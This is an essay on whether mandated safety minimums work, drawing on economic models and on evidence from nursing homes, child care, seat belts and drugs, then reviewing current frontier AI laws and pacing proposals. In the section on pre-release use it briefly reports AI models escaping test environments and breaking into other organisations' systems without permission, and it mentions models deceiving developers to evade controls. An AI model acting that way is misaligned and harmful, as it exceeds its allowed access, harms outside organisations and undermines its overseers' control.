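In Tsoy's model of a language-model provider and its business customers, imposing a minimum safety level on either side never reduces safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simple cost function and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly.

In Tsoy's model, the provider and its business customers both improve safety by collecting training data, and each extra piece of data costs the same. The customers add to the provider's data until they reach a target level of safety, at which more data would no longer be worth its price.

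Suppose the target is 100 units of safety and the provider supplies 40, so each customer adds 60. Requiring customers to meet a floor of 90 for final safety changes nothing, because they would reach 100 even if the provider did less. A floor of 120 makes each customer add 80, which raises final safety to 120.

The provider also has a reason to keep contributing. In Tsoy's model, it invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards. If a unit costs a customer $1,000 and the two sides have equal bargaining power, a provider that cut its contribution from 40 units to zero would have to accept $20,000 less from each customer. In Laufer and colleagues' game, by contrast, the companies settle the split before the developer decides how much to do, so the developer keeps its full share however little it contributes.

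This difference in timing is enough to remove the backfire from the worked case, even with Laufer and colleagues' costs. If the developer builds first and the companies then agree on a flat fee that splits the specialist's gain equally, the specialist keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so it adds 1. The developer adds 0.5, and final safety is 1.5. If the law then requires the specialist to bring final safety to at least 1.4, the developer still adds 0.5. If it added nothing, the specialist would have to spend so much on safety that it could pay a fee of only 0.42, compared with 1 when the developer adds 0.5. The developer would then earn 0.42 after its costs instead of 0.75. A stricter floor of 1.8 would lead it to add 0.6.

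The risk of a backfire depends largely on when the companies set the price. A business that buys access to an existing model is closer to Tsoy's case, while a partnership that fixes the revenue split before the developer trains the model is closer to the case in Laufer and colleagues.

The two models also give different results for floors on the developer. In the example based on Tsoy's model, requiring the provider to supply 70 units instead of 40 would leave final safety at 100, because each customer would cut its own contribution from 60 to 30. The customers would save money, since one provider's work serves all of them, but only a requirement above 100 would make the finished products safer. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a specialist adds the same amount whatever the developer has done, as long as the specialist's own floor does not bind.

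Competition has a better effect on safety in Tsoy's model than in a winner-take-most race. A customer with a safer model has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so customers generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. With five firms that sell similar products, and accident costs that halve whenever the amount of safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas can give a safety target nearly twice the level that would maximise that profit. But very strict safety minimums may lead customers to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

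Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers smaller errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more safety data and cost firms money through fines or lost reputation. Laufer and colleagues' model also counts safety only as far as it brings in revenue. Customers have much less reason to pay for a lower chance of catastrophe, because it mostly protects people who aren't part of the sale. A floor on that kind of safety has less voluntary effort to displace, but regulators also cannot rely on companies to exceed it to attract buyers.

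## What did mandated minimums do in other industries?

Nursing homes in the United States provide some of the best evidence on how firms respond to a mandated minimum. *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standard Regulations on Nursing Home Staffing, Quality* (Bowblis and Ghattas, 2016) reports that 40 states had rules on total nurse staffing by 2004. Inspectors visit every home that takes public money about once a year. Staffing is usually measured in nursing hours per resident per day, so a home with 100 residents whose nurses and aides work a total of 300 hours a day provides three hours.

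Regulators set minimum staffing hours for nursing homes because hours can be counted, while good care is harder to observe. Many residents have dementia and cannot easily judge their care. The hours can come from registered nurses, who have the most training, from licensed practical nurses, or from nurse aides, who provide most of the direct care. Aides need only 75 hours of training and cost the least, so when a rule counts everyone's hours equally, hiring aides is the cheapest way to comply.

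### Meeting the number with cheaper staff

A 1999 California law raised the minimum staffing for nursing homes from 2.7 to 3.2 hours per resident per day, which put nearly three quarters of the state's homes below the new standard. Matsudaira (2014), in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare*, compared homes by how far they fell short, since the homes that had to hire most should have improved most if extra staff improve care. Homes did hire in proportion to their shortfall, and aide hours rose by 10 percent on average and by up to 30 percent at some homes. But Matsudaira found no effect on patients' health or on the homes' overall quality.

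*Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) compared California and Ohio, which had both tightened their staffing rules, with other states. Total nursing hours rose by 5 percent. Homes also shifted their staff mix from professional nurses towards aides and employed fewer people in jobs the rule did not count. Even so, inspectors found fewer severe violations, and some conditions that need intensive nursing improved.

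The two studies' findings differ on whether residents benefited. One possible reason is that Matsudaira compared Californian homes with each other, which would miss any improvement they all shared.

California raised its minimum again in 2018, to 3.5 hours, and added a separate minimum of 2.4 hours for aides. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared the state with neighbours that had not changed their rules. Total hours rose by 4.8 percent, and aides accounted for about four fifths of the increase. Three of 13 quality measures improved at the 10 percent significance level, and only one of those at the 5 percent level. With 13 measures, chance alone would produce about one result at the 10 percent level.

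The separate minimum for aides did nothing to stop homes from economising on trained nurses, since it covered the staff they were already inclined to hire. In 2019 about 90 percent of homes met the overall minimum and about 70 percent met the one for aides.

Minimums for trained nurses seem to work better. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?* follows nursing homes across the country from 1996 to 2005 and estimates that requiring another half hour of licensed nursing a day raised the quality of care by 25 percent, mainly because low-quality homes improved. Minimums for direct-care staff in general had no significant effect, perhaps because homes found ways around them. But another half hour would have been a large and expensive increase, since the homes that Bowblis and Ghattas studied provided just under one hour of licensed nursing a day in total.

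### What did homes above the minimum do?

Some of the models in earlier sections predict that a minimum leads firms already above it to take even more care. New Mexico and Vermont provide a test. Neither had a minimum for total nursing hours until the early 2000s, when New Mexico required 2.5 hours and Vermont 3.0, both with little warning. Bowblis and Ghattas divided the 104 nursing homes that stayed open into three groups by their staffing before the rule. The comparison group was the homes at the new minimum or up to 10 percent above it, which had no need to change.

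| Staffing before the rule | Homes | Average distance from the minimum (hours) | Change relative to the comparison group (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the minimum | 42 | about 0.2 below | +0.31 |
| Up to 10% above (comparison group) | 21 | slightly above | – |
| More than 10% above | 41 | about 0.9 above | −0.30 |

If every home is counted equally, the cuts at well-staffed homes offset more than nine tenths of the increase at poorly staffed ones. These cuts are the opposite of what Ronnen's model predicts for a seller above the standard. They look more like the result in Garella's model, in which the better firm cuts back.

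That figure is uncertain. Either change could plausibly have been less than 0.1 hours or more than 0.5, and some of the movement may have happened without any rule. A home that was temporarily short of staff before the rule would land in the bottom group and then recover, while a home that was temporarily well staffed would land in the top group and then fall back. Bowblis and Ghattas checked that the groups had similar trends beforehand, but that does not exclude this kind of return to normal.

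Chen and Grabowski's results help somewhat, because homes in their comparison states would have drifted in the same way. They too found that the best-staffed quarter of homes cut back, in this case on aides. The response therefore seems real, though its size is uncertain.

It is less clear that residents lost anything. At the well-staffed homes, the share of residents who developed contractures, a stiffening of the limbs that regular movement can prevent, fell by 7.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and the share in physical restraints fell by 5 points. Bowblis and Ghattas had expected both to rise. They found no significant change in pressure ulcers or feeding tube use. At the poorly staffed homes, where care should have improved, none of the four measures changed significantly. The minimum changed the number of hours, but the changes in hours did not reliably predict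 these outcomes.

Licensed nurses' share of nursing hours fell by about four percentage points in the homes that had to add staff. In New Mexico, these homes seem to have cut registered nurses while hiring aides, whereas in Vermont they hired more of both.

### Cuts that the rule did not count

Homes can also pay for extra nursing by spending less elsewhere. In *Nursing Home Staffing Requirements and Input Substitution*, Bowblis and Hyer looked at inspections from 1999 to 2004 and found that homes employed fewer people in housekeeping, food service and activities when states required more nursing hours. This happened both with minimums for licensed nurses and with minimums for direct-care staff in general, so a rule that prevents one kind of substitution can still allow another.

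A regulated number can improve by more than the thing it is supposed to measure, as happened when California set minimum ratios of nurses to patients in hospitals. *The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* reports that the ratios in medical and surgical units rose substantially, but surveys of nurses showed no effect on the number of registered nurses working in Californian hospitals or on their hours. Some hospitals had closed, which reduced the demand for nurses, and others had reclassified existing staff.

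### Did regulators close the gap?

The federal government tried to set a national minimum in 2024, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, issued a rule requiring nursing homes to provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. CMS (2024) required at least 0.55 of those hours to come from registered nurses and at least 2.45 from aides, and let homes fill the other 0.48 with any nursing staff. A registered nurse also had to be on site at all times.

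Homes could no longer have met the total by adding only aides, but they could still have replaced practical nurses with aides. These staffing minimums also did not protect cleaners or kitchen workers.

The rule never took effect. In July 2025 Congress barred CMS from enforcing it until late 2034, and two federal courts struck down its main provisions. CMS then repealed those provisions, effective February 2026. Its *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care* (2025) argued that a single national standard ignored local shortages of nurses and could force homes to close, especially in rural and tribal areas.

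The states' own minimums raised staffing in nursing homes without causing the feared closures, according to a study by Rachel Werner and colleagues of nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states over 14 years. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, described the study in March 2026. Labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year per home, but revenue from patients rose by about $546,000.

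Werner called the extra revenue a bit of a mystery. Homes may have taken more patients whose insurance pays well, or states may have raised their payments. LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, pointed out that the study did not examine whether homes had saved money by cutting other staff, such as housekeepers. The extra nursing hours came mainly from practical nurses and aides, so the study is weaker evidence about a rule that requires registered nurses.

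Werner's team projected that the federal standard would save about 13,000 lives a year. That is hard to reconcile with the small changes in California, although the federal standard would have required more registered nurses and California's did not.

### Who pays for better child care?

States limit how many children each adult at a child care centre can look after and require staff to have certain qualifications. The economists Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao followed centres and local markets over time and reported in 2011 that stricter rules raised quality, especially in richer areas. The rules also reduced the number of centres, mostly in poorer areas. Families who kept their places gained, but some others had to turn to relatives or to informal care that the rules hardly covered, so their children did not benefit from the higher quality at the remaining centres.

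Which firms leave matters as much as how many. Chipty and Witte (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations*, found that an excessively high standard can drive out good childcare providers, lowering both the average and the best quality in the market. If no providers leave, both can rise. Good providers may then improve further to stay ahead of rivals that the law has forced to catch up, as in Ronnen's model. This is the main evidence from these industries that a minimum standard can raise care among firms already above it, but the effect depends on the standard being low enough for firms to stay.

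Minimum wages had a similar mixture of effects. *Minimum Wage, Worker Quality, and Consumer Well-Being* (Brown and Herbst, 2024) studied how child care firms responded to minimum wage increases. The firms raised prices, gave each worker more children to look after and accepted fewer children in government-subsidised places, but they did not cut jobs.

Quality still improved. Fewer workers left, and workers invested more in their own training and interacted better with the children. More children per adult should have made care worse, but better workers seem to have more than made up for it. The firms' adjustments undid only part of the gain here, and parents bore much of the cost.

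### Do people drive faster in safer cars?

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim that people undo a safety rule. In the 1960s the United States began to require seat belts and other protective equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the equipment. Peltzman argued in 1975 that the rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks. Some of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died. Economists now call this kind of response to safety rules the Peltzman effect.

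Later research has mostly found much smaller responses. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used differences in when American states passed seat belt laws to study their effects. If belts make drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise as more drivers wear them. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this, and belt use reduced road deaths overall. Belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated, but the results give little reason to blame careless driving for the difference.

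Comparing states over time is a stronger method than Peltzman's, which relied heavily on projecting how many people would have died nationally without the rules. Many other things changed on American roads in those years, and with a projection it is easy to mistake one of them for a response to seat belts.

Drivers also have many reasons not to speed up that a seat belt does not change, such as traffic, the price of petrol and fines. In the earlier example of two racing firms, the firms undid the whole gain from a floor when danger was their only reason to hold back, but only a third of it when speed was also costly. Driving resembles the second case, and it already has a common rule on speed, the speed limit.

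Most important, ordinary drivers get no reward for arriving before other drivers, so their small response to seat belts is weak evidence about how racing firms would respond to mandated precautions.

### When being first matters

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied racing among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and get most of the credit if they publish first. The field suits such a study because its public database records standard measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein found that the proteins with the most scientific potential attracted the most competition. Researchers finished those projects faster and produced lower-quality structures.

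Important proteins might be harder to work on. To check, Hill and Stein looked at researchers in large publicly funded consortia, whose careers depend less on publishing first. The pattern was weaker among them, which suggests that much of the haste came from the race. No regulator set a minimum in this case, so the study doesn't show whether one would solve the problem. It does support the race models' assumption that competition to be first reduces care, and does so most when the prize is large.

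Drug companies race each other to market under a mandated minimum. Since 1962, American law has required them to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe before they can sell it. No company can win by skipping the trials, so they compete on what the law leaves open, such as which drugs to test, how quickly to recruit patients and how many trials to run at once. Much of this speed does no harm, because the regulator reviews the evidence before the company earns anything from sales.

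Pressure for speed can also lower the minimum itself. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration has approved some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs, such as shrinking tumours, and left confirmation for later. This may help patients who cannot wait, but it means companies need less evidence to start selling these drugs than others.

Until deregulation in 1978, a federal board controlled American airline fares, so airlines could not win passengers by charging less. They competed by adding flights and improving the service on board instead. Many planes flew half empty, and the cost of the empty seats used up much of the profit that high fares should have produced. In the early 1970s the board tried to limit this competition by letting American, United and TWA agree to restrict capacity on some major routes, but the government eventually stopped controlling fares. The airlines'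 response resembles that of an AI lab that meets a testing rule and then competes harder on speed, although the fare controls had nothing to do with safety.

### Which conditions keep offsets small?

A mandated minimum works best when firms cannot meet it with a cheaper substitute for what the regulator wants. Minimums for licensed nurses improved care, while minimums for nursing staff in general did not, because a nursing home cannot pass off an aide as a licensed nurse. AI safety work has no equivalent of a nursing licence, so a developer could relabel capability research as safety work, much as Californian hospitals reclassified their staff.

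Offsets also stay small when something else restrains the behaviour that the mandated minimum doesn't cover. When seat belt laws were introduced, speed limits and the ordinary drawbacks of driving fast already restrained drivers. The high costs of chips and staff should restrain AI developers somewhat, but they face no equivalent of a speed limit.

The timing of the reward matters too. A drug company can't earn money from selling a drug until the drug has met the standard. An AI developer that has to pass tests before releasing a model can't sell it until then either, but it can use the model internally in the meantime, including to build the next one. A drug company gets no comparable help from an unapproved drug. A rule that applied before internal deployment would bring AI closer to the drug case.

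Mandated minimums have some advantages in AI as well. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a regulator could examine each of them closely. Nursing home inspectors have thousands of homes to visit, and in California nearly a third of homes missed one of the minimums. Frontier AI companies also have far more money than a child care centre in a poor neighbourhood, so a moderate minimum is less likely to drive them out of the market, though it could still deter smaller developers.

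In most of these industries, firms undid part of a mandated minimum's effect simply to save money. AI developers have that motive too, and the race gives them another. They could therefore undo more of a minimum's effect than nursing homes did, unless the rule also limits how they use the time and computing power they save.

Offsets would also be harder to detect in AI. Researchers could tell that extra hours in nursing homes had done little because they could count pressure ulcers, and they could test Peltzman's claim because governments count road deaths. Regulators could likewise count everyday failures of AI systems to check whether a floor had reduced them. But they would have no count for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they might not learn that developers had offset the benefit until it was too late to raise the floor.

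## What do current AI rules require, and what do they leave free?

Current laws mostly hold frontier developers to their own promises. California requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and New York will require the same from January 2027. The European Union also requires developers to reduce the risks they find, but it sets no fixed limit on how much risk may remain. None of these rules restricts how fast a developer may work.

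### California enforces the developer's own plan

California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with large revenues. Each must write a plan describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the precautions it takes when a model has them, its use of outside testers, and the risks of using its models internally. The plan must address catastrophic risks, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

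The statute leaves the content of the plan to the developer. A company could promise only mild precautions and still comply, as long as it published the promise and kept it. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it didn't require it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* criticizes every law now in force for not requiring a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

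An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties and other critical harms (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

SB 53 does set minimums for disclosure. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

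A developer that breaks its own plan can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. In Han and colleagues' race model, penalties this small compared with the prize do not change what firms do, although a real company would also worry about its reputation.

The fines also give companies a reason to promise less, because a company that promises ten weeks of testing and does eight breaks the law, while a rival that promises two weeks and does two complies. A company can also weaken its plan at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

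Even when a company breaks its own safety plan, the violation can be hard to prove, because the company wrote the plan and so has a strong claim to know what it means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its plan required for models with high hacking ability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work alone for long periods.

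### New York and Illinois add reporting and audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) closely follows California's law. Developers must describe their plans "in detail" and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this difference a marked departure.

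New York also dropped a rule about the level of care. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text, which the governor signed in March 2026, has no such ban. It lets a new state office require more reporting but doesn't expressly let the office decide how safe a model must be.

In May, Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the act, introduced a bill to fill that gap. The bill, also published by the New York State Senate (2026), would require the office to write minimum standards for developers' plans by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Developers would then have to meet a minimum level of safety as well as have a plan. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows the bill in committee, with no action since the day he introduced it.

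For now, New York is preparing to enforce the weaker version of the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated team in November and that large developers must register by 1 January.

Illinois passed the third state law in July 2026. It was the first to require a yearly outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits and safety plans start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York had considered audits but dropped them. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

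The Illinois auditors will see documents that the public cannot, including unredacted safety plans. According to Wilson Sonsini, they will judge whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on plans. They can catch a company that ignores its plan, but they cannot reject a plan for requiring too little.

### The European Union comes closest to a floor

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models adequately secure.

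The EU differs from the American states in requiring developers to mitigate risks. A developer that found a serious risk, described it honestly and did nothing about it could comply with SB 53 if its plan allowed that, but it would break the AI Act. However, the act sets no figure for how far the developer must reduce the risk.

Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, each developer writes the first version of the standard by defining levels of risk, deciding which are acceptable and explaining why. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

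The European Commission can challenge that version. It can evaluate a model itself, demand more safeguards and, if necessary, restrict the model or take it off the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

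The EU rules could therefore set a minimum standard for outcomes, but how strict it is would depend on what the Commission is willing to reject. A developer that expects little scrutiny has the same reason to set itself an easy standard as it does in California.

### Federal law has no floor, and state laws still stand

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, and no federal statute overrides the states' safety laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

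Several bills would change this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July Obernolte put forward the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that another draft, the Great American AI Act, closely follows the state laws. A federal law like that would also rely on companies' own plans.

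Senate negotiators have discussed stronger rules. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Such a design duty would be a true safety floor, but the reported power to block a model covers only its release, not earlier work on it.

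The president has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. An order in June created a 30-day window in which security agencies can examine new models before release. The order gives the agencies no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September.

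In practice the government has held models back anyway. ARI says that in June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which ARI calls de facto licensing. This is a poor substitute for a common minimum standard, because it applies to one model at a time and gives an advantage to rivals whose models aren't held back. Companies also can't prepare for a standard that hasn't been published.

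### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training as well as after release. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and companies should make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
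2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

On paper, this is more than California or New York requires, since neither state requires an outside audit, but there is no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The Trump adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

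The accord may have a little indirect legal force through SB 53, which bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have the accord's controls could be fined, though it could still avoid a fine by openly dropping them.

| | Status in December 2026 | Who decides how much care is enough | Outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
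| SB 53 | In force | The developer | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The developer | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer, subject to the Commission | The Commission can evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The developer | Yes | None |

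The accord also does not limit speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, and that even with a much higher safety minimum, labs would undo about a quarter of its benefit.

It is harder to establish whether real companies behave like Gan's labs. Much of the evidence on how they compete predates the laws, so it can show which margins they compete on but not how much the laws have pushed them toward those margins.

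### How much to promise

If the law only enforces a company's own plan, the company can weaken that plan to keep up with rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its plan, the Preparedness Framework, to allow weaker requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

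Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Under the new policy, it would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

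ARI finds that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them over the past two years.

Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this behaviour, because a firm that is more careful than an equally capable rival loses the race. Kaplan's argument is therefore reasonable, but it shows why a law that enforces voluntary plans cannot replace a minimum standard that applies to every firm. OpenAI's exception is part of its plan, so if OpenAI used it properly, it would still be following the plan, and California would have no reason to object under SB 53.

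### How long to test before release

None of the laws sets a minimum testing time. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its risk summary when it releases the model, so outsiders may have no chance to respond before the release.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one told the paper that they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Shorter tests are not always worse, but automated ones mostly check for dangers people have already thought of.

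Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. SB 53 now prohibits this delay for the models it covers, because developers must publish the summary by the time of release. The disclosure rules therefore remove some ways of saving time, although a developer can still meet them with a short summary of a short test.

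Companies can also ignore what their own staff find. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. SB 53's employee protections may make it easier for staff to report such warnings to the state, but they don't require the company to address the warnings before going ahead.

### How fast to do research

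A developer may put as much of its computing power into capability research as it likes and start on its next model whenever it likes. Competition affects the timetable. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, and moved staff from other projects to improving ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of competition.

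This is evidence of a race to release products, which is only part of what matters for safety. A company can release small improvements often while its underlying research continues at the same pace, or hold back releases while its research speeds up.

Public commitments to safety have not removed the pressure. On the day that OpenAI's president signed the accord, the company announced a range of more autonomous products. Basu notes reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. In one sign of restraint, Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company with public shareholders might find it harder to justify a pause.

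### Using a model before its release

A model can be dangerous while only its developer has access to it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly address this risk. A developer's plan must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the state receives summaries of any risk assessments. But the public safety report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others, and neither state can stop internal use under these laws, even if a summary is worrying.

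Developers' duties under the EU's AI Act likewise depend mainly on whether they put a model on the European market. The act's preamble excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Once a company sells the model in Europe, it must also consider risks that arose during development.

A company can use an AI model internally without releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release because the model was so good at hacking, and gave access to selected partners instead. Its own staff had already been using the model. Limiting access was probably safer than selling the model to everyone, and many safety advocates want longer waits before release. But a rule about public release would have covered neither the staff's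 use nor any advantage Anthropic gained from it.

Some recent accidents happened before release too. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have reported similar incidents.

A company might not have to tell California about an accident like these. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. An actual catastrophe can also count, as can a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but a break-in that did limited damage and involved no deception would fall outside the definition. The companies disclosed these cases anyway, but a lab more worried about its rivals or its share price might not.

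### Using AI to build the next model

No current law limits a firm's internal use of a model to help build its successor. This is the internal use that matters most, because a small head start can then grow.

AI companies openly compete to automate AI research. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an AI system working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Its engineers had used early versions to find errors in the model's training and to analyse test results. The model was therefore already doing useful research work before OpenAI had to publish a safety report on it.

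Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that AI research could take a developer outside the rules altogether. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Suppose a developer uses a covered model to find a much more efficient design, then trains an equally capable successor with half the threshold amount. The developer's plan has to cover its frontier models, but the successor wouldn't meet the statute's definition of one. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

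### Where to work and sell

Developers cannot easily avoid state AI rules by choosing where to operate. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a developer could escape it by keeping a model out of the state, but would lose a large market. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that frontier developers will offer their models nationwide, so the three similar state laws effectively set a national standard.

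Meta has been willing to give up some European business. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not let people or companies based in the EU use the models directly, although they could use products built on them. Meta has complained about several European laws, and it's unclear how much the AI Act contributed to the decision.

A company can move research abroad more easily than it can give up customers, at least for a model it does not yet want to sell. It could train a model in a country without safety rules, use it there to improve the next one, and comply with American and European law only when it was ready to release something. OpenAI and its partners are already building a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, though they seem to be attracted by electricity and investment rather than weaker safety law. There is little sign so far that the leading American developers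 have moved research abroad to avoid safety rules. Current rules require so little of research that there is hardly anything to avoid, but a strict limit on speed would give developers a much stronger reason to move.

### Amodei's wait between generations

Two proposals from November 2026 would restrict capability itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. The law would also let the government block risky training, and a lab that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

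The wait applies where existing laws leave labs the most freedom. How much it would slow a lab depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose the next generation takes 360 units of research, and a lab completes one unit a day with its old models and two with its new one. Without the wait, the lab finishes in 180 days. If it has to wait 90 days before using the new model, it completes 90 units in that time with its old models and the other 270 in the next 135 days, so it finishes after 225. The 90-day wait delays it by only 45 days.

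If the new model does ten units a day, the same wait has a much larger effect. The lab needs 117 days to finish instead of 36. A fixed wait therefore matters more as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when a fast race would be most dangerous.

During the wait, labs could still buy more chips or put more of their computing power into research with the old models. They might also avoid the wait by improving in many small steps, so that no single model counted as "much stronger". A regulator could prevent this by measuring progress since the last model that went through a wait. Foreign labs would not have to wait unless their governments adopted the same rule, so the wait would use up part of any American lead.

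The evaluators inside the labs would be essential because, while an inspector can see whether a model is on sale, only someone with access to a lab's systems can tell which model its engineers are using. Their presence could also reassure each lab that its rivals were waiting too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress is one of the main reasons restraint breaks down.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

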